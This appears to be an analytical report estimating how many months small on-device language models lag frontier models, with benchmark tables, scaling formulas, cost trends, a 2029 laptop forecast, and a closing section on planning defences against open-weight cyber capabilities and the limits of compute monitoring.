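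## Testing narrow jobs, everyday questions and long tasks

Recalling obscure facts is close to the worst case for a small model. Small models do best at a single narrow job, because a developer can devote all of a model's few billion parameters to one skill. Everyday questions fall in between. Tasks with many steps are hard for small models even when each step is easy.

### Narrow jobs

Rosenblat (2026) argues in *When Smaller Models Win*, republished by O'Reilly, that a small model trained for one job can do it better and more cheaply than a frontier model. When that happens, the lag is zero, because the small model becomes the frontier on that job. If the small model were compared only with general-purpose models, the lag would be negative. In published tests, though, small specialized models more often match a strong general model than beat the best one.

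Chess puzzles are a good test because a chess engine can check every answer. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved almost none of their puzzles. The engine Stockfish supplied the best moves for 39,000 training puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a short explanation of each solution as if the solution were not known in advance. Training the small model to imitate these explanations raised its score to 40.9%. Further training on new puzzles, with a reward only for the correct first move, produced the final model, C1-4B, which scored 48.1%.

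| Model | All 900 puzzles | Beginner | Expert | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1-4B | 48.1% | 65% | 22% | 178 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 32% | 11% | 3,227 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.8% | 65% | 19% | 6,418 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 88% | 44% | 3,182 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 95% | 31% | 12,193 |

C1-4B beat the model that wrote its explanations, and it used far fewer tokens. But GPT-5 came out seven months before the paper, so the lag is about seven months. It would be 11 months if o3, which the researchers didn't test, could also reach 48.1%.

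A specialist model's advantage over general models may not last. Tang and colleagues attribute general models' weakness at chess to a shortage of training text that explains the game step by step. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30.1% at chess, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.4% eight months later.

The number of parameters wasn't the main limit on C1-4B. After the imitation stage, an 8-billion-parameter version scored only 1.3 points higher, while increasing the training set from 8,000 to 39,000 puzzles doubled the score. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with just 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million chess positions. KinGPT found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles, against 53.6% for C1-4B on different puzzles with the same 20 themes. GPT-5 scored 85.2% on the same puzzles as C1-4B.

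KinGPT can only suggest chess moves, and its skill is narrow even within chess. A version trained only on positions from full games found the best move in 2.2% of positions in a set of checkmate puzzles. It had only 55,000 training positions, so a shortage of data may partly explain the low score.

Small specialists come closer to a zero lag in negotiation. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six games. Two are about sharing out objects, two about haggling over a price, one about agreeing a job offer and one about arranging a meeting. The model received a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each game. For a buyer, the reward was:

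reward = (highest price − agreed price) ÷ (highest price − lowest price)

The bargaining range runs from the lowest price to the highest. The researchers trained a separate specialist model for each of six games, then trained a single model on all six, one after another.

| Game | Before training | Specialist | One model for all six | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal (sharing) | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
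| CaSiNo (sharing) | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist (price) | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.540 | 0.746 |
| Marketplace (price) | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.985 |
| Job interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.702 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.625 | 0.708 |

The specialists averaged 0.619, slightly below the 0.625 scored by GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, so the lag is about 16 months. They also scored slightly above GPT-5.2, which got 0.613 and came out only eight months before the paper. That isn't enough to show a shorter lag, because newer general models don't always negotiate better than older ones.

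The best result was in the calendar game, where the model trained on all six games beat every OpenAI model in the study, including GPT-5.5. Its measured lag there is zero, but the margin is only about one standard deviation, and the study didn't test frontier models from other companies.

The clearest win over a frontier model came from a specialist model with 30 billion total parameters, which is too large to count as small. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained it to act as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the model earned a reward of 0.41, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.18 as the buyer.

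Results on web research are mixed. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 71.3% on GAIA-Text, a set of research questions, against 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then about six months old. On the six other tests with scores for both, the small model scored higher on two and lower on four.

### What a specialist loses

Training a model for one job can damage its other abilities. The calendar specialist's score fell from 0.318 to 0.167 on Craigslist and from 0.479 to 0.311 on the job interview. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on maths raised a model's share of correct answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format, such as to write only in lowercase.

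The damage depends on how similar the jobs are. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, because both games are about price. The order of training matters too. When Hua and colleagues taught the six games in a deliberately bad order, the average score was 0.562 instead of 0.627.

Developers can limit the damage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the chess study, LoRA reached 38.8% after the imitation stage, close to the 40.9% from training the whole model. A phone could therefore store one general model and a small add-on for each job. Developers would still have to collect training examples for every job, and the phone would need a way to select the right add-on for each request.

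### Everyday questions

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many ordinary requests a model running on a user's own hardware could handle. It used 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each query was a single message with no follow-up.

A local model succeeded on a reasoning or multiple-choice question if it answered correctly. On the ChatGPT prompts, GPT-4o compared the local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success. For chat, the claim that local models do as well as a frontier model is therefore based only on a comparison with Qwen3-235B.

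The study counts a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters. That includes GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters in total and ran on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory.

| Year | Local model | Total parameters | Queries answered successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 71.3% |
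| 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 49.3% |
| 2025 | Best of more than 20 models for each query | Various | 88.7% |

The three models that the study picked as the best of their year all have at least 4.5 billion parameters. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with Qwen3-4B lowers the 2025 result from 71.3% to 49.3% and the improvement since 2023 from 48 percentage points to 26.

The study's headline figure of 88.7% is even less informative about small models. It counts a query as answered if any of the local models succeeded, but real software would have to choose the right model in advance. Qwen3-4B scores 39 points lower, partly because the headline figure includes larger models and partly because it uses the best answer, chosen afterwards.

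Small models improved quickly. Qwen3-4B (April 2025) slightly beat Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) with half as many parameters. But both are open-weight models, so the nine months between them don't measure the lag behind the frontier.

The yearly figures don't measure that lag either, because the researchers judged the models from all three years against the same answers. Frontier models were improving over the same period, so local models could have answered more queries every year while staying just as far behind.

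The chat comparison is also a poor measure of the strongest models' ability. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89.2% of the prompts, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro (89.5%) and well above GPT-5 (81.9%). GPT-5 did much better than GPT-OSS-120B on the reasoning questions, so the judge was probably responding partly to style.

Progress was slowest on the hardest sixth of the reasoning questions, where the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.7% between 2023 and 2025. The increase was small partly because of how the researchers chose this group, which contains the questions that models couldn't solve in August 2025.

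The success rate is lower still on a phone. Qwen3-4B, quantised to 4 bits, successfully answered 38.0% of a sample of the queries on an iPhone 16 Pro, taking about 37 seconds per query. On a Mac, the 4-bit model answered 44.5%.

The measure in the study's title, accuracy divided by power use, rose 5.3-fold in two years. The researchers split this into a 3.1-fold gain from models and a 1.7-fold gain from chips. The 3.1 is 71.3% divided by 23.2%, so it includes the benefit of choosing a model with 120 billion parameters. With Qwen3-4B instead, the gain from models would be 2.1-fold.

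### Why small errors matter more in long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing t steps is:

success = pᵗ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

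length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

A small difference in accuracy per step becomes a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 60 times as often as one that gets 95% right, and it can complete tasks five times as long at the same success rate. When the error rate is low, halving it roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

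A small gap on a short test can become a long lag on longer tasks. Two models whose success rates on a single step differ by only four percentage points can differ fivefold in the length of task they can complete. METR found that the time horizon of frontier models on software tasks was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a fivefold difference takes about 16 months to close.

### When errors are not independent

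The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. If it notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do any harm, the success rate per step becomes:

success per step = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − c)

A model that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its mistakes ends up with 99% of steps right. Those repairs raise its chance of completing a 100-step task from 0.6% to 37%. Learning to check its work can therefore help a small model as much as making far fewer mistakes.

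An outside checker can do some of this work, though few everyday jobs have one as reliable as chess does. Tang, who trained KinGPT, also gave checkmate puzzles to RedPajama 3B, a general model with no special chess training. In ten independent attempts at each position, it produced at least one legal move in 50.8% of positions. When a program explained what was wrong after each attempt and listed the legal moves, the figure rose to 95.3%.

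Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. This gave the models all the knowledge they needed and left them nothing to plan. Most got the first step right almost every time, although the two 4-billion-parameter models were less reliable. By the fifteenth turn, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested this way, had made a mistake in more than half of the tasks.

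The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation. The more mistakes there were in a model's earlier answers, the more often it made new ones. With the mistakes removed, accuracy still fell as the conversation grew longer, but by less. For a model that behaves like this, the formula overestimates performance on long tasks.

Larger models kept going for more turns, but they were just as vulnerable to earlier mistakes. Reasoning before each answer largely removed that vulnerability and let models do more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, failed at four steps, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Small models can learn to reason too, so they may gain a lot on long tasks without getting larger. Combining many parallel answers from a small model didn't reproduce the advantage of a larger one.

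The formula can be too pessimistic when some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and fails 2% of steps on the other half. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not the 37% the formula predicts. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, seem to behave somewhat like this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that agents tend either to do fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. It treats the independence of errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption.

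Long tasks also use up a model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once. *LiteResearcher* reports that its 4-billion-parameter model often ran out of context on BrowseComp, where answering one question can require reading more than 20 web pages. The model's limit was 128,000 tokens, and a phone's memory would usually require a lower limit.

### MiniCPM5-2B as an agent

MiniCPM5-2B, with 2.6 billion parameters, shows how uneven a small model can be as an agent. Artificial Analysis published these results in September 2026:

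| Test | Task | MiniCPM5-2B | A larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work | 831 | Granite 4.2 8B: 647 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service | 21% | Granite 4.2 8B: 8% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Questions about long texts | 59% | Ling 3.0 Tiny: 60% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 26% | Granite 4.2 8B: 31% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Computer tasks through typed commands | 9% | Qwen3.5 9B: 29% |
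| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 9% | Gemma 4 12B: 16% |

It also scored 0% on CritPt, the test of research-level physics.

The score of 831 on office work looks close to the human baseline of 1,000, but it isn't a percentage. It is an Elo rating, which comes from comparing pairs of answers. If the test uses the standard Elo formula, the model's chance of winning a comparison with the human baseline is:

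1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1,000 − 831) ÷ 400)) ≈ 27%

Differences in scoring may explain part of the difference between office work and typed commands. A report with a few mistakes can still win a comparison, but a computer task usually fails if one essential step goes wrong. Suppose a typical Terminal-Bench task took 20 steps and errors were independent. MiniCPM5-2B's 9% would then mean about 89% success per step, and Qwen3.5 9B's 29% would mean about 94%. A difference of about five points per step would make the larger model about three times as likely to complete the task.

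Training matters as well as size. MiniCPM5-2B beat Granite 4.2 8B on office work and banking with about a third as many parameters, so its developer may have focused training on that kind of task.

We can't convert any of these results into a lag in months without scores for older frontier models on the same tests. METR's time horizons would help, but none is known for a recent small model. Software repair tests would also help, but they seem to lack dated comparisons with old frontier models.

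Any such comparison should use the same agent software for both models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small agent test in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 8.6% of GAIA tasks and the 235-billion-parameter version solved 5.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model in *LiteResearcher*, trained specifically to search, scored 71.3% on the text-only version of GAIA. The difference between those results is far too large for model size to explain, and a lag calculated from them would mostly measure differences in training and agent software.

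## Projecting the lag forward

Past lags can predict future ones only if small models keep catching up for the same reasons and at the same pace. Developers of small models have relied mainly on more training text per parameter, better text, distillation, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems.

### What lets small models catch up

The number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, Epoch AI found. Recent models train on about 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla paper recommends. That paper's formula for prediction error gives a rough idea of how much this helps:

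error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ T^0.28

N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the size term is 0.22. The text term is 0.36 at 80 billion tokens, which is Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, and 0.16 at 1.6 trillion, 20 times as many. Another twentyfold increase, to 32 trillion tokens, would lower the error by less than half as much as the first, and the size term would still be 0.22. But DeepMind fitted these constants in 2022, and better text or training methods could lower them.

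Better training text also helps, as it did for Phi-3-mini. Erdil (2024) points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that developers can improve a model without making it larger by using more computing to generate each training token.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems. The other only learned to imitate answers produced with R1.

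| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Both copies had the same size and starting point, so the advantage of 7 to 26 points came from the stronger teacher. The copies are too large to count as small models, but the 4-billion-parameter chess model C1-4B followed a similar pattern. Imitating another model's explanations brought its score level with that model's, and reinforcement learning then raised it higher. Distillation may therefore bring a small model close to its teacher, while reinforcement learning can improve it further on tasks where a program can check the answers.

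If small models catch up through distillation, the lag can't shrink to zero, because the teacher model has to exist first. An outside developer must wait for access to the teacher, collect its answers, train on them and test the result. The teacher's owner can lengthen this process by hiding the model's reasoning or limiting who can use it. The owner can also avoid most of the delay by distilling its own model before release, as DeepSeek did when it published R1 and its distilled versions on the same day. But the 32-billion-parameter distilled version still scored below R1, so it matched an older frontier model rather than its teacher.

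### When the lag would be constant

Capability density, the amount of ability a model has for its size, makes it possible to calculate a lag. Suppose a frontier model with N parameters is exactly as dense as the best small models on the day it comes out. A small model with n parameters then needs N/n times that density to match it. If density doubles every D months, the wait is:

lag = D × log₂(N/n)

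Here log₂(N/n) is the number of times n must double to reach N. PaLM is 142 times the size of Phi-3-mini, which is 7.15 doublings. With the densing law's later estimate of 3.5 months per doubling, the formula gives a lag of 25 months, and the actual lag was 24.

That agreement is mostly luck. PaLM was much less dense than the best models of its time, since Chinchilla nearly matched it on MMLU with only 70 billion parameters. The formula gives a lag of 15 months from Chinchilla, but the actual lag was 25.

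| Frontier model | Small model | Test | Predicted lag in months | Actual lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Phi-3-mini | MMLU, 60% | 25 | 24 |
| Chinchilla | Phi-3-mini | MMLU, 60% | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | Phi-3-mini | BIG-Bench Hard | 31 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA Diamond | 35 | At most 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | Hunyuan-4B | GPQA Diamond | 20 | Less than 15 |

The predictions use Epoch's estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and Erdil's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o. Small models caught up with both sooner than the formula predicts. One reason is that a small model needs only one good test result to count as a match, while the density figures combine five tests. For obscure facts, where density has barely risen, the formula predicts too short a lag. The formula is more useful for working out whether the lag should grow or shrink than for predicting its length.

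The lag stays constant only if D × log₂(N/n) does. With the size of small models capped, either frontier models must stop growing or density must rise ever faster. Suppose frontier models double in size every year. Each year's frontier model is then one doubling further away, which adds 3.5 months to the wait. Successive matches come 15.5 months apart instead of 12, so by the calendar the lag grows by:

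12 × 3.5 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 2.7 months a year

If frontier models started at GPT-4's size and doubled in size every year, keeping the lag constant would require the doubling time of density to fall from 3.5 months to 3.1 months after one year and 2.2 months after five. Phones with more memory could also keep the lag constant by letting small models grow, but those models would eventually exceed the 4.5-billion-parameter limit.

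A calculation based on training compute gives a similar answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and that more efficient methods add a two- to sixfold gain. A small model can't use more compute by growing, but it can train on more text. If its text grows 3.1-fold a year, its effective compute grows 6- to 19-fold, compared with 10- to 30-fold for frontier models. Under the earlier rule for unequal budgets, the lag would then grow by 1.7 to 2.5 months a year. The true figure could be higher, because extra text helps a model of fixed size less and less, or lower, because distillation lets the model benefit from the compute used to train its teacher model.

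### Frontier models shrank, then grew

Frontier models did not keep growing after GPT-4. Erdil inferred the sizes of later models from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. GPT-4o is therefore probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Erdil warns that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. An error that large would change the predicted lag by only 3.5 months.

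| Model | Released | Total parameters | Predicted lag for a 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 31 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion (estimate) | 20 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 400 billion (estimate) | 23 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 33 months |

Erdil attributed the shrinkage largely to the surge in demand after ChatGPT. When a company expects to run a model for millions of people, it saves money by training a smaller model on more text. Distillation, the Chinchilla finding that models should be trained on more text, and the long outputs of reasoning models also favored smaller models. Several of these were one-time changes, so Erdil expected models to start growing again and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

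That forecast is hard to check because the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says OpenAI likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so growth was not steady. But the largest open-weight models of 2026 were much larger than those of 2024. Kimi K3 is about seven times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out two years earlier. Some observers guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, which would make the predicted lag 40 months.

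If these sizes are roughly right, the lag should be shorter for scores that frontier models first reached in 2024 than in 2023, and longer for scores they first reached in 2026. The fifteen matches fit the first prediction, with a median lag of 15 months for frontier scores from 2022 and 2023 and 10.5 months for those from 2024. But the later matches use more maths tests, on which small models catch up quickly. The lengthening can't show up yet, because a score from mid-2026 with a lag of 33 months wouldn't be matched until 2029.

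A steady lag so far is therefore weak evidence about the lag over the next few years, because small models were catching up with frontier models that had temporarily stopped growing.

### How fast the required computing falls

Estimates of how quickly AI is becoming more efficient vary from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues measured the training compute needed for a given capability, using this relationship:

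capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k describes how much capability rises with compute, and b describes the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

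e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall, while the full range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of this estimate, so it omits one of the main ways small models catch up.

A more direct method is to find the first model that reached a certain capability, then see how little compute later models needed to match it. Ho and colleagues got estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year this way, with a median of about tenfold, and considered the method unreliable. The same kind of calculation for models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, gives a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of almost 60-fold. A few unusual models can greatly distort that average, since the fall in compute at one score level is 30,000-fold.

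The direct method gives higher figures partly because it includes distilled models but leaves out the compute that went into their teachers. It also selects the most efficient model at each level, which favours models that were tuned to the tests or whose compute was underestimated. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes sense when predicting how soon someone else can cheaply copy an ability, because the copier doesn't pay for it. But it makes progress look too fast when the aim is to predict how quickly the frontier itself will advance.

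Neither figure is a rate at which models shrink. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. If a developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a dense model's size falls by only the square root of the fall in compute:

months for size to halve = 24 ÷ log₂(yearly fall in compute)

| Yearly fall in training compute | Time for the required size to halve |
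|---|---|
| 6-fold | 9.3 months |
| 10-fold | 7.2 months |
| 16-fold | 6.0 months |
| 60-fold | 4.1 months |

Even the 60-fold estimate implies that models shrink more slowly than under the densing law, which has size halving every 3.5 months. Developers can shrink models faster than the table suggests by training on more text per parameter, but this takes more compute. The 16-fold estimate happens to match the step from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, in which size halved about every six months.

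Alibaba's models show that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance can fall much faster than model size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about one eleventh of the training compute. The older model had only 2.4 times as many total parameters, because most of the reduction in compute came from using few of the newer model's parameters at a time. The improvement was therefore large for a developer training a model, but modest for someone waiting for one that fits on a phone, since memory use depends on total parameters.

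### Why falling prices say little about phones

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, then tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score.

Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their profit margins. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which many companies compete to host, and divided out the improvement in chips. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. This part matters most for phones, because cheaper data-centre chips and thinner margins don't help a model run on a device the user already owns. If the whole threefold gain came from smaller models,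 the required model size would halve every 7.6 months.

Other price estimates differ mainly in what they count and when. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a 13-fold fall each year, a figure from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, which covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games. The price falls 75-fold a year when a score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest.

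The number of tokens a model needs also matters. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold. On a phone, needing an eighth as many tokens would matter more than the price, because the user waits for every token.

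By contrast, Zhu found that posted prices for the same models fell only about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for quality roughly halved. The cost per completed task stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Both findings can be right, because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model for a fixed score, whereas Zhu's task measure reflects how many tokens newer models use.

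Gundlach and colleagues also found that running frontier models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Older abilities are getting cheaper, but it is harder for small models to keep up as frontier models use more computation for each answer.

### A forecast for 2029

Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, forecasts that a model as good as Claude Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air by 2029. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, so if "by 2029" means January 2029, the implied lag is about 31 months.

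Pateder starts from frontier models' rising scores on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, assumes that the best open-weight models are about four months behind, and adds a further delay for models that fit on a laptop. The forecast covers only benchmark scores. Pateder expects real-world performance to follow 6 to 12 months later, between July 2029 and January 2030. The forecast assumes that laptops won't improve, which makes it cautious.

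The density formula gives the same date. A MacBook Air with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for a model of about 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each, along with its cache and other software. If Fable 5 has the 10 trillion parameters that some observers presume for Mythos, density must double nine times before a laptop model can match it, which takes 31 months at 3.5 months per doubling. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the size of Fable 5 is a guess. Still, halving that guess would bring the date forward by only 3.5 months. The doubling time matters much more, since each extra month per doubling would delay the date by nine months.

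| Assumption | Lag | Same benchmark score on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the fifteen small-model matches | 11 months | May 2027 |
| Longest of those matches | 20 months | February 2028 |
| Density doubles every 3.5 months | 31 months | January 2029 |
| Density doubles every 6 months | 54 months | December 2030 |

The 2027 date is plausible for a single test of maths or short programs, but not for Fable 5's abilities as a whole. Pateder sees Fable 5's main advantage in demanding software engineering, and small models do worst on long tasks. A date between early 2028 and the end of 2029 seems reasonable for most benchmark scores, but long projects and obscure knowledge would take longer.

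*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, eight times as much as a MacBook Air has, scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10, so that rate is no basis for a forecast. Some of the gain also came from compression, because the later model fitted in memory only after heavy quantisation.

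Many users won't need to wait for a small model that matches Fable 5. Pateder noticed little difference between Fable 5 and earlier Claude models on questions about cooking or cars. Small models only need to be good enough for tasks like these, and they may be already.

### Planning for dangerous capabilities

For someone planning for misuse, the most useful lag to know is often that of open-weight models of any size, because an attacker who can rent powerful chips doesn't have to wait for a model that fits on a laptop. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimates this lag for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April. They warn that some scores come from only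 a few tests.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, and open models had still not matched it, so the lag at that score was at least six months. The best closed models had by then reached 171.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anyone still using the 2025 figure would have overestimated how long they had by two or three months. Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months is at the top of AISI's range, but it doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because the two used different tests.

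Nobody seems to have measured the additional wait for a small model in cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond it was about six months, for a total of 12 to 13 months if cybersecurity were similar. If a small model instead had to catch up with an open model as large as Kimi K3 at the densing law's pace, that wait alone would be 33 months. For an attack ability that first appears in a frontier model in December 2026, these assumptions give three dates:

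- June or July 2027 for an open-weight model that runs on rented or expensive hardware
- around the end of 2027 for a small model, if it catches up as quickly as on GPQA Diamond
- early 2030 for a small model, if it catches up at the densing law's pace

The range for small models is too wide to justify waiting for the later date. If a defence takes a year to build, work on it should begin when the frontier model first shows the ability. Starting then also gives defenders more time if the company shares the finding before release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, which would be a sizeable addition to a six-month warning period.

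The estimate should also depend on the type of ability. A program can check whether an attack on software worked, so the skill suits reinforcement learning, and a small specialized model might learn it sooner than lags on general benchmarks suggest. Small models should take longer to become capable of attacks that depend on many obscure facts, unless they can search for those facts. They should also take longer to become capable of attacks with many steps, although a person who corrects the model's mistakes could shorten that delay.

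A company that rents out chips can keep customer records and close accounts, but no company can intervene when someone runs a model on their own laptop. Safeguards that depend on a provider may therefore keep some value after an open model that needs rented chips catches up with the frontier, but lose it once a model small enough to run on a laptop does.

Controls on training have a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover ever smaller amounts of computing, because better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering what a given ability requires. It assumes methods improve threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. At sixfold a year it would take about 280, and at 60-fold about three. Even strict monitoring of large chip clusters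 would probably miss training like the final stage of VibeThinker-1.5B, which cost about $7,800.
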